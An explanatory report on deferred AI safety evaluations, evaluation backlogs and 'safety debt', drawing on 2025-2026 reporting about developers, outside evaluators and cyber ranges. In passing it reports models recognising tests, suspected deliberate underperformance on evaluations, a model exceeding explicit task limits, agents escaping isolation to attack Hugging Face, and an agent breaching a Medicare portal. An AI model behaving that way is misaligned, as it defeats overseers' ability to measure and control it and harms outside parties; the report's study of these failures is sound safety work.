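# Deferred Safety Evaluation of Deployed AI Systems and the Risk of Evaluation Backlogs

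## What is a deferred safety evaluation, and what is a backlog?

A safety evaluation is a planned test of whether an AI system can cause, or does cause, a specified kind of harm. Testers may ask a chatbot for help with making a weapon, have a coding program try to break into a practice network to see how far it gets, or attack the filters meant to block harmful requests. An evaluation is due on a set date or when the system changes. If the system stays in use past that point and nobody has finished the test, the evaluation is deferred. The evaluation backlog is all the evaluations that are due but unfinished at a given time.

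Developers rely on safety evaluations because they cannot predict all of a model's abilities from its design. An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, and it picks up unplanned abilities along with the intended ones. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided tests for very large harms into two groups. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Alignment evaluations measure whether it tends to use those abilities harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues warned that testing before release takes time and suggested a possible legal minimum for that time. They also expected testing to continue after release, because users find unforeseen applications and developers keep updating the model.

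*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. A deployed system is the model in real use with its prompts, tools, safeguards and users, whether inside or outside the company that made it. Use inside the company matters because, according to the report, the leading developers have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public.

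Suppose a company tests a chatbot in January with short questions, finds that it refuses dangerous requests, and releases it. In March, engineers enlarge its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from a few pages to several books. In June, they give it tools to read web pages and send email. The model is the same throughout, but a user might now be able to get a harmful request past the filter by burying it deep in a long document. A web page might also contain hidden instructions that lead the chatbot to email the user's files to a stranger.

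Each of these weaknesses is a hidden fault, which is a fault that the people responsible don't know about. The fault rate, λ, is the expected number of new hidden faults per unit of time. Two faults in six months would suggest about four a year, though that number is only illustrative, and a real company could estimate the rate only from faults that somebody eventually found. Coverage is the share of hidden faults that an evaluation would find. Repeating January's short questions in July would find neither fault. Adding long documents would find one, so coverage would be a half. Exposure is the time a hidden fault is in use, weighted by how much harm it can do in that time. The email fault is three months newer than the document fault, but it may do more damage in a day than the other does in a month, so it can easily have the larger exposure.

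An evaluation interval is the time or amount of change a company allows between evaluations of the same system. A trigger is an event, such as adding a tool, that makes an evaluation due regardless of the date. Whether the chatbot has a backlog in July depends on these rules. If the company requires one evaluation a year, the next is due in January and the backlog is empty, even though both faults are still present in the deployed chatbot. If new tools and longer context windows are triggers, the backlog has two entries. A count of overdue evaluations therefore reflects a company's rules as much as its testing, and a company with no rules will always have a count of zero.

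### Three forms of deferral

The most visible form of deferred evaluation is release before testing is finished, but it is hard to establish from outside because late reporting and late testing look the same to the public. In spring 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that testing had taken place before release and that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. After Google published a short card, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston told Fortune that the delay, and the absence of results from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), suggested that the testing was still incomplete. He allowed that Google may instead have finished testing and chosen to hold the results back until every user had the model. OpenAI's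 card for its Deep Research product also came weeks after the product, and that alone doesn't show that the tests were late.

A developer may also test one version of a system and not repeat the tests after changing it. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models, which appear to run the ordinary model several times in parallel and pick the best answer. For GPT-5, OpenAI judged the ordinary version's safety results to be "strong proxies" for the Pro version's and did not rerun most of the tests. It made an exception for biology, because the extra computing can raise scores and the ordinary model was already near the company's threshold for high risk. GPT-5.4 Pro followed in March 2026, and the only system card published with it covered the ordinary version. The LessWrong post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art) reports finding no public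 safety tests of the Pro version. The problem was noticed when a biology benchmark was run on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake instead of the ordinary model, and the score was noticeably higher.

That is a single, unplanned measurement, but it counts against the assumption that a model's test results still hold after a change in how it runs. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, since extra machinery around a model should add little risk if the underlying model is safe however people prompt it. But only a new test, at least on a sample, can settle whether that is so. The post described a catastrophic risk from GPT-5.4 Pro as highly unlikely, and it was corrected after readers pointed out that the practice went back to an earlier model, o3-pro. At that time, the policy researcher Miles Brundage had asked only that a company say so if it skips the full assessment because it expects similar results. Much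 of the disagreement over this form of deferral is about which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

Testers can also start an evaluation and leave part of it for later. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, received its first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, twelve days before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled with AI help from published documents, reports that Apollo expected the new experiments it needed to take a long time to develop and gave no formal assessment "at this stage". That wording allows for a later assessment but sets no date, which makes an unfinished test easy to lose track of.

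Anthropic faced the same shortage of time when it tested that model. Its uplift trials compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. These trials and its red-teaming take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of the model, not on the version it released. It then compared the two versions' automated test scores and concluded that they had similar dangerous capabilities.

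### Late evaluations and poor ones

A late evaluation would find the fault but has not happened yet, while a poor one happens on time and misses it. Lateness adds to exposure, poor quality lowers coverage, and a developer can have both problems at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo ran some tests on Claude Opus 4.6, it found that the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that the results could not be reliable evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere. These tests were on time but uninformative, and better ones would have been late.

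Most of Anthropic's automated benchmarks for whether the model could substantially help a state weapons programme had also become saturated, meaning that the model scored too high for the results to rule the capability out. Anthropic therefore relied on expert red-teaming and uplift trials, which it had run on the earlier snapshot. Similar scores near a benchmark's ceiling are also weak evidence that two versions of a model are alike. In a separate test of whether the model could do harm rarely enough to escape notice, Anthropic got so little effort from the model that it doubted the value of the result, and it had no replacement test ready.

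Other measurements point to the same weakness in tests that developers can run on schedule. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) examines scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps and use tools. It concludes that testing the bare model misjudges the safety of a system that will run with scaffolding, and that models differ by an order of magnitude in how much scaffolding affects them. Just switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed the safety scores.

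If the imaginary chatbot's maker reruns January's tests on the bare model in July, the evaluation is on time and its entry leaves the backlog, but the email fault remains. In one respect this is worse than leaving the entry in the backlog, because nobody has a reason to look again.

### From technical debt to safety debt

Engineers call work that they put off in order to ship "technical debt". The idea dates to 1992, when the programmer Ward Cunningham compared releasing first-draft code to borrowing money, saying that a little debt speeds things up if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. As jyn points out in *technical debt is different from technical risk*, programmers now mostly use the term for any shortcut that slows them down later. In 2015, D. Sculley and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning. They argued that learning systems have all the upkeep problems of ordinary code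 and others of their own, such as unstable data. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts the debts in them into 31 types.

Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018) introduced the term "safety debt" in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects*, which draws on their work building drone software in short rounds called sprints. The software had to control up to 50 drones in the air together and keep them at least 3 metres apart. The team finished early versions of the first requirement before it had collision avoidance it could trust, so it added a temporary rule that flight routes must not overlap, which let field tests continue. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser used "safety debt" to mean the "unfulfilled safety obligations" that a team takes on when it puts a working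 release ahead of meeting the safety requirements. They wanted the team to list these obligations at the end of every sprint.

Their project also shows that such a list cannot include faults that are still hidden. The drones had a feature that let a human pilot take over from the software, and the team had tested it and flown with it many times. Then a new pilot, using the same code, took over with the throttle pushed fully down, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. Afterwards the team recorded the fault as a hazard, wrote a requirement that the drone hover at handover, and relied on pilot training until it could build a proper fix.

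Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, widened the term, defining AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between the safety approach a system has and the one it needs. An evaluation backlog is one part of this debt. Anthropic's failed test for rare, well-hidden harm is another, even though no finished replacement was waiting for staff.

The financial terms carry over fairly well. Principal is the work needed to close a gap today, and interest is the extra work that builds up while the gap stays open. Each tool the chatbot's maker adds, for example, will create more combinations to test, and switching email off will get harder once customers depend on it. Exposure is the harm that the open gap makes possible. It has no real counterpart in a bank loan, because the people at risk may never have heard of the developer.

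### A debt card for the chatbot

Wallich and Douglas propose that developers keep a register of "debt cards", each of which links a safety claim to its evidence and to the organisation's decision about the gap between them. Many firms already keep a risk register, which lists risks with an owner and a plan for each. A debt card is narrower because it starts from a claim that goes beyond its evidence. A card for the chatbot's email tool in July might look like this (all entries are illustrative):

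| Part of the card | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Safety claim | The chatbot does not send users' private files to strangers |
| Evidence | January evaluation: short questions, no tools |
| Gap | No test with web pages that carry concealed instructions |
| Principal | Two testers for three weeks |
| Interest | More combinations to test with each new tool |
| Exposure | Every user with email switched on, every day |
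| Can harm be contained? | Files leave in one minute; staff need 24 hours to notice and 2 to switch email off. No |
| Decision | The user must approve each email until the evaluation is complete; one named owner; a deadline |

The containment line matters most. Harm is containable if it takes longer to occur than the company takes to detect and mitigate the problem. The email fault fails this test because harm takes one minute, while detection and mitigation take 26 hours. The document fault might pass. If a misuser would need two weeks to turn the chatbot's answer into damage, and the company would notice within three days and repair the filter in one more, the company would have ten days to spare. It could reasonably send its testers to the email tool first and leave the document gap for a while. Wallich and Douglas accept that carrying some safety debt in this way is rational, but they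 oppose repeatedly putting off repayment without keeping track of it.

Making users approve each email does none of the deferred evaluation. Like the drone team's ban on overlapping routes, it lengthens the time to harm while the proper test has yet to be run.

The inequality is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. A company estimates its detection time from the faults it has detected, so the estimate leaves out any that its monitoring misses. Mitigation can also be slow. Bengio and colleagues note that repairs after deployment disrupt the services that depend on a model, and that current measures at that stage have limited effect. If a developer has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone may keep a copy, and there may be no way to withdraw it. An optimistic guess about any of the three times can turn a failing card into a passing one, so each guess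 needs evidence.

### Why this debt is harder to manage

Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why safety debt in AI is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. First, capabilities and contexts shift unpredictably, so the size of the debt can change even when nobody changes the code. Second, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, whereas a team with messy software usually knows how to clean it up and lacks only the time. Third, the harm falls largely on third parties. Fourth, adversaries or the AI systems themselves may exploit a gap.

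Some of these reasons are more specific to AI than others. The drone team's debt also threatened bystanders, and attackers look for neglected security holes in ordinary software too. Tukur and colleagues link 12 kinds of security weakness to technical debt in AI systems. The scientific problem is more specific to AI. Apollo's trouble with Claude Opus 4.6 is an example, because it is not clear that more staff would have produced a test the model could not recognise. The possibility that the system itself takes advantage of the gap is also more specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse in evaluations than in other settings.

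Wallich and Douglas offer the register as a complement to existing safety work, one that totals gaps from the bottom up, tracks how evidence degrades over time and handles uncertainty better. A tester might object that good evaluations are scarce, that cards take up the time of people who could be designing them, and that a register of saturated benchmarks protects nobody. But better tests alone would not do the register's job. An excellent evaluation from January is no evidence about tools that arrived in June, and somebody has to notice the mismatch before anyone can schedule a new evaluation. Managers can also use cards with "benchmark saturated" in the evidence line to see where a better test would be worth paying for.

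The objection still has some force, because a card can record only a gap that somebody has noticed. Apollo knew that its tests were compromised because the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test. If the model had recognised the tests without mentioning it, the evidence line would have looked sound.

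## Are evaluations of AI systems falling behind?

Measuring an evaluation backlog directly requires knowing how many evaluations were due under a developer's rules and how many of those the developer had finished. Journalists and evaluators have mostly published indirect evidence, such as testers' accounts of their deadlines, the number of hard tasks left in a test suite, and the publication dates of outside results. Most of this evidence suggests that evaluators are under strain, but some suggests the opposite, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

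### Less time to test

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its new models from months to days. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story drew on eight people familiar with the matter and also described the tests as less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, and sometimes less than a week with newer models. Some researchers inside the company also said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI responded that it still put safety first, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

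This is testimony about one company, nearly all of it anonymous. In the response City AM reports, OpenAI doesn't dispute the shorter deadlines but argues that better methods make up for them. That is partly believable. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, estimated that three weeks of analysis by AI models matched a year of manual attempts to break into software, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. But a program can immediately check whether a break-in worked. Uplift trials won't shorten in the same way, because participants still need time to do their tasks. If OpenAI tests a "near final" model, it is also assuming that its last changes don't affect safety.

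Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported a similar complaint in July 2026, with some testers getting days to study a model before release where they used to get weeks. The two stories don't establish a trend, since the earlier one describes a drop from months to days by April 2025 and the later one a drop from weeks to days more than a year afterward. Testers with plenty of time also have less reason to talk to a reporter. Still, two different accounts, 15 months apart, both describe testers getting less time.

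Axios also found that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage. Such a cap can lower a score as well as delay it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran models on seven benchmarks with different budgets of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Success rates on software tasks rose by about 25 percent when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. About 8 percent of cybersecurity tasks were solved only when the budget went above ten million. If a tester runs out of allowance, the evaluation may still be counted as finished in a backlog, but it will understate what the model can do.

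### Few evaluators and costly tests

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that tests models from the leading companies. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers even though it had raised plenty of money. According to Business Standard, it had around 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million.

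METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more cheerful. It reports strong interest from candidates and excellent new researchers, some from top PhD programmes. Both accounts come from METR itself, one given to the press while it was recruiting and the other to its donors. They could both be true if the hires were good but too few. The headcount is the firmest fact here. METR has about 35 people, not all of them testers, and it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a few months.

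Money does matter for some tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, Canal said, EquiStamp would have to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for information about each flaw, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. This is one contractor's estimate for an unusually expensive kind of test.

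### Tests that models have outgrown

The evidence on saturated tests is stronger, because evaluators have published counts. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. Estimating it requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, because without failures METR can't locate the model's upper limit.

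By early 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the best AI models failed. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR estimated the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 could complete at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In March METR tested an early version of Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, and estimated 16 hours or more. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite were that long, and METR stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

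METR has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published the update on November 20, about eight months after the Mythos test, and OpenAI released at least three new models in between. Even then, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. The eight-month gap is inferred from two dates, and METR was testing models throughout, but it gives a rough idea of how long a good evaluator can take to replace an outdated test.

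AISI had the same trouble with its cybersecurity tasks, the longest of which takes a human expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. By May 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were solving nearly all of the longest tasks, even under a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that without the limit, AISI could not have calculated a time horizon. AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks to break into. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step corporate attack in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete an industrial-control range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

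In response, AISI built Zero Energy, a hardened network for a fictional research company, with no deliberately planted entry points. It took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI admitted that the speed of progress had caught it off guard, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

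AISI cautioned that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Even so, Zero Energy is no longer useful for measuring the next model, because two models in a row have already solved it on every attempt.

Comparing the $168 with the five months suggests that the bottleneck is designing tests. Once a test like this exists, running it is cheap and takes less than a day, but designing it takes months of work by people who are in short supply. The evaluations most likely to fall behind are therefore those that no one has built yet. AI may eventually help design them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The same article adds that the newest models are now "borderline above the bar" on such design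 tasks, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

Other sources also report that tests wear out fast. According to The Next Web's *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests built to measure them* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, and David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said that its AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent or more on 10 of 37 benchmarks that models must answer without writing out their reasoning, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. These 37 benchmarks measure general ability, not harm, so the results bear on safety only indirectly.

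A developer whose hacking test is saturated can still assume that the danger is real and concentrate on safeguards. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it placed at "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in its safety framework. But safeguard tests saturate too, and a near-perfect score on one is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 99.99 percent on a test in which users try to override higher-priority instructions. Either the protection is very good or the attacks in the test are too weak, and only testing with stronger attacks can show which.

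### From release to the first outside result

Independent evaluators reported on most of OpenAI's 2026 releases before or soon after the models reached the public. Longer delays would be likely if outside evaluations were badly behind.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is dated June 26, 2026, before the model's public release. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* puts that release a little under two months before September 3, which means July. For GPT-6 Astra, findings from AISI and Apollo Research were available at launch. AISI found that the model would sometimes go beyond its task, for example with a simulated attack on a software supplier, even when the limits of the task were explicit, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol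 in ChatGPT Work*. Its launch-day system card contained results from AISI and two private evaluators, Irregular and SecureBio, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Model | Public release (2026) | First outside safety result | Zero Energy result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 5 | None found in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* | Not among the models AISI reported on |
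| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | June 26, before release | December 1, about five months after release |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | Launch day | December 1, 89 days after release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | Launch day | December 1, 14 days after release |

The gaps are calculated from publicly recorded dates. For the three main models, the first outside result was on time. The hardest test came later, but the 89-day gap for GPT-6 Astra makes the result seem more surprising than it was, since OpenAI had already rated the model Critical at release. The real gap in the table is the Pro version.

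Four releases from one developer are a small sample, and OpenAI does give outside testers access. Even timely results don't settle much when they disagree. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed GPT-6.2 Astra performing slightly worse than its predecessor, while a separate evaluation by Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is a guess, though OpenAI itself found more signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated.

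### Two incidents that surfaced late

Hidden faults can be found through evaluations or by noticing the damage they cause. Two incidents in 2026 suggest that noticing the damage can take months. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the tip was marked as spam, but that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

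Both cases show lag, but neither shows that a skipped or postponed evaluation caused the harm. Anthropic listed the tip among unintended actions that Claude took during evaluations and internal use, so some of those actions happened during testing. The delays matter more for the estimates on a debt card. The imaginary chatbot's maker allowed itself 24 hours to notice a leak. At two real developers with far more staff, about two or three months passed before the people affected knew, though some of that may have been slow disclosure rather than slow detection.

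In a third incident, in July, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during safety testing and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted several days, and hundreds of agents eventually joined it, according to Business Standard. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, concluded that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, the evaluations that developers now schedule before launch start too late. OpenAI has since added alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

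### Signs that testing is keeping up

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing body for AI, has reported more than 40 evaluations. Without knowing how many were due, we can't determine from this count whether a backlog exists. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their work with outside evaluators, but finds open questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence.

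Developers' own testing is probably the best evidence against a growing backlog, because much of it now runs without waiting for people to be available. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used automated attackers to look for ways past the safeguards and repeated attacks that had worked in earlier rounds. It also tested the model on a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted signs of misbehaviour. It monitors the model's use of tools after release. When scores on the usual benchmark for exploiting software flaws reached 100 percent, OpenAI built a new one from flaws of the previous three months, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra scored 39 percent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 percent, so the scores again show a difference between models. Updating a test within one release cycle is much faster than the eight months at METR, at least for skills that a computer can score.

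All of this is OpenAI's account of its own work, though the company does disclose mistakes. Its change log for the system card shows that on September 22, 19 days after release, it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly. The correction is some evidence both that testing was sloppy under time pressure and that it continued after launch.

METR would also dispute that evaluations should be timed against release dates. In early 2026 it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, along with how the companies monitored them. Afterward, it thought that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for addressing risks from misaligned models than assessing each model at its public release. On that view, a model released without a new outside report is not overdue for evaluation if the last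 assessment covered it and was recent enough.

### Why developers put evaluations off

Competition is the obvious pressure on testing time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Financial Times that the companies are "all in a rush", and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) connected the shorter tests to fears of an arms race. Release dates show how quickly models are replaced. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by 75 days, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it largely through comparisons with Anthropic's newest model. If a company replaces its best model after 75 days, four more weeks of testing would take up more than a third of that time. This calculation is only illustrative, since the older model still earns money afterwards, but it explains why a sales department may see a delay as long even when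 testers consider it short.

The second reason is that the developer pays for the delay while other people bear much of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four more weeks of testing would cost a company $20 million in lost sales and prevent, on average, $50 million of harm, nine-tenths of it to outsiders. Testing would save the company itself only $5 million, so it releases now, and everyone combined is $30 million worse off. No one at the company has to be reckless for this to happen. In the incidents of 2026, the outsiders were a rival firm's users, a health scheme and a police department. Miriam Vogel, who heads the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, news organisations and other companies that deploy it, which puts them a step further from any decision about testing.

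Outside evaluators need the developer's permission to do their work, which may discourage them from pushing back. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed both short testing windows and limited access to this. An evaluator who says publicly that five days were not enough may be refused access next time. Complaints are therefore more likely to reach the public through unnamed sources, and some probably never do.

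Some pressures work in the other direction. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI decided in August to slow the development of its most advanced models, and it paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards until that work complied. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3.

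## How does a passed evaluation go out of date?

An evaluation result describes one system on one date, however much time the testers had. It applies to a particular version of the model, with the tools and permissions it had then, the people who used it and the attacks that testers knew about. If any of these changes, the result may no longer describe the system. Some changes happen at a visible moment, so a company can make them triggers for a new evaluation. Others add up to drift, which is change in a deployed system's behaviour that no announced update explains and that nobody can schedule.

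### Changes to the system

The simplest case is the release of a new model version. GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into AISI's Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra could. A finding that OpenAI's best public model could not break in would therefore have been true in August 2026 and false on September 3. But OpenAI announced the release, so anyone relying on the older result could tell it no longer applied.

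A model can also change while its name stays the same. Anthropic gave AISI a version of Claude Mythos Preview and then a newer checkpoint, a copy of the model saved later in development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer checkpoint did better on cyber tests and was the one that completed the simulated industrial network. AISI knew which checkpoint it had, but an ordinary customer sees only the name, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) notes that developers disclose little about when they update their models.

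New tools and permissions can change what a system does without changing the model. The imaginary chatbot's email tool and longer context window did this, and January's testers couldn't have found the resulting faults because the chatbot had neither feature yet. If the chatbot may also send email without asking, no person can catch a mistake before the email goes out. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) cites a benchmark called GAP, on which safe behaviour in text did not necessarily carry over to the actions a model took with tools.

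### Changes around the system

New users can make an old result misleading even if the software never changes. One well-documented example comes from lending, though it concerns accuracy rather than safety. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used records of 1.35 million loans to train a credit-risk model on loans made before 2010 and test it on each later year's loans through 2018, because economic cycles and new regulation change who borrows and who repays. People also adapt to the system. In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) give the example of underwriters who rely on a recommendation engine for ten years and lose the independent judgement that the original evaluation assumed they had.

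A passed evaluation can also go out of date when attackers improve. No model defeated AISI's simulated industrial network until the newer Mythos checkpoint did. AISI's networks of this kind are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to part of the network, so this is weak evidence about real companies, but it shows how a stronger attacker can overturn an earlier result. An evaluation of a chatbot's filters can go out of date in the same way, because a test run in January can only include attacks that testers knew about then.

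Testers may also find better ways to draw out abilities that a model already had. GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks on every attempt under a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI uses to keep models comparable over time. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and thinks performance would keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. A result from a small budget therefore becomes more misleading as users get cheaper tokens and better software for running the model.

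### Systems that learn while in use

Most current chatbots do not learn from their users. The developer trains the model, freezes its weights, tests it and then releases it. When a chatbot recalls someone's name or reads an uploaded file, it is looking up information, and its weights do not change.

The Oxford initiative considers what would happen if a model kept changing its weights while people used it. Its example is CodeBot, a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its evaluation by refusing to write malware. After release, CodeBot learns from every suggestion that programmers accept, reject or correct. It becomes better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. Over thousands of conversations, it also learns to give in more often when users object to a refusal, because most of them turn out to have a good reason. It might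 even learn to recognise the formal style of an evaluation and behave more carefully there than elsewhere. After six months, the original report no longer describes the model accurately, even though nobody has attacked it.

The initiative says such an evaluation has a "half-life" but doesn't estimate it. Harmful behavior would also be harder to fix. A company can delete a harmful document that a chatbot looks up, but researchers don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. The effects of safety training are stored in those same weights, so new learning can overwrite them. Constant testing wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model would learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without getting safer.

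The initiative proposes a drift bound, a limit on how much a model may change from the version that testers evaluated. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The initiative also proposes checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, which could take fewer resources than testing behaviour again. But current methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model doesn't change. The initiative wrote in January 2026 that learning of this kind had not arrived at scale in the most advanced models, and it thought this was still fairly far off by the standards of AI.

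### Which changes can trigger a test

Whether a change can act as a trigger depends on who can see it when it happens.

| Change | Who can see it at the time | Can it trigger a new evaluation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced model update | Everyone | Yes |
| Update behind a fixed name | The developer | Yes, for the developer; customers see only drift |
| New tool, longer context, wider permissions | The company that makes the change | Yes |
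| New users and uses | Nobody, unless someone monitors use | Only if the monitoring has a threshold |
| Better attackers | The attackers | Only once defenders learn of the method |
| Better ways of drawing out abilities | Whoever finds them | Only once they share them |
| Learning in use | Nobody, because each step is tiny | Only through a limit on the total change |

Monitoring can detect some kinds of drift and trigger a response. Rahman and Tabassum compare each year's loans with earlier ones to score how much the borrowers have changed. A low score leads to no action, a moderate score leads to adjusting the model's probabilities only if they have also become unreliable, and a high score leads to retraining. With well-chosen thresholds, this rule gave steadier performance than retraining every year and cut the cost of interventions by about 73 percent, with a modest loss in how well the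 model ranked borrowers.

The rule works because a lender eventually learns who repaid. A chatbot's maker rarely learns whether an answer helped someone do harm, so it has no comparable record for setting a threshold. It can monitor how people use the chatbot, but for what monitoring misses, it must rely on regular evaluations that aren't triggered by any particular event.

### Approvals that expire within one run

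Evidence can also go out of date in seconds. In some software that adjusts itself as it runs, a controller monitors the system and proposes an action, and an approver, which may be a language model, accepts or rejects it. The system may have changed by the time the approval arrives. Shraga and colleagues measured how often this would matter in five simulators: a wireless sensor network, a cloud-computing service, a self-repairing online marketplace, an image-recognition service and a queue of computing jobs.

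They recorded runs of each simulator and used a fixed rule to decide whether each proposed action was acceptable. In the sensor network, for example, the rule set a limit of 10 percent on lost data packets. They then applied the same rule to the same action in the state recorded several steps later and compared the two verdicts. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3 percent of actions in the job queue and 48.4 percent in the sensor network, with the other three simulators in between.

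These percentages include actions that started out unacceptable and became acceptable. Shraga and colleagues separately measured only actions that the rule had first accepted, and 3.4 to 24.7 percent of those were unacceptable eight steps later. They also had four language models act as approvers for the sensor network. Between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of the models' approvals were invalid eight steps later, but some of those approvals were wrong from the start.

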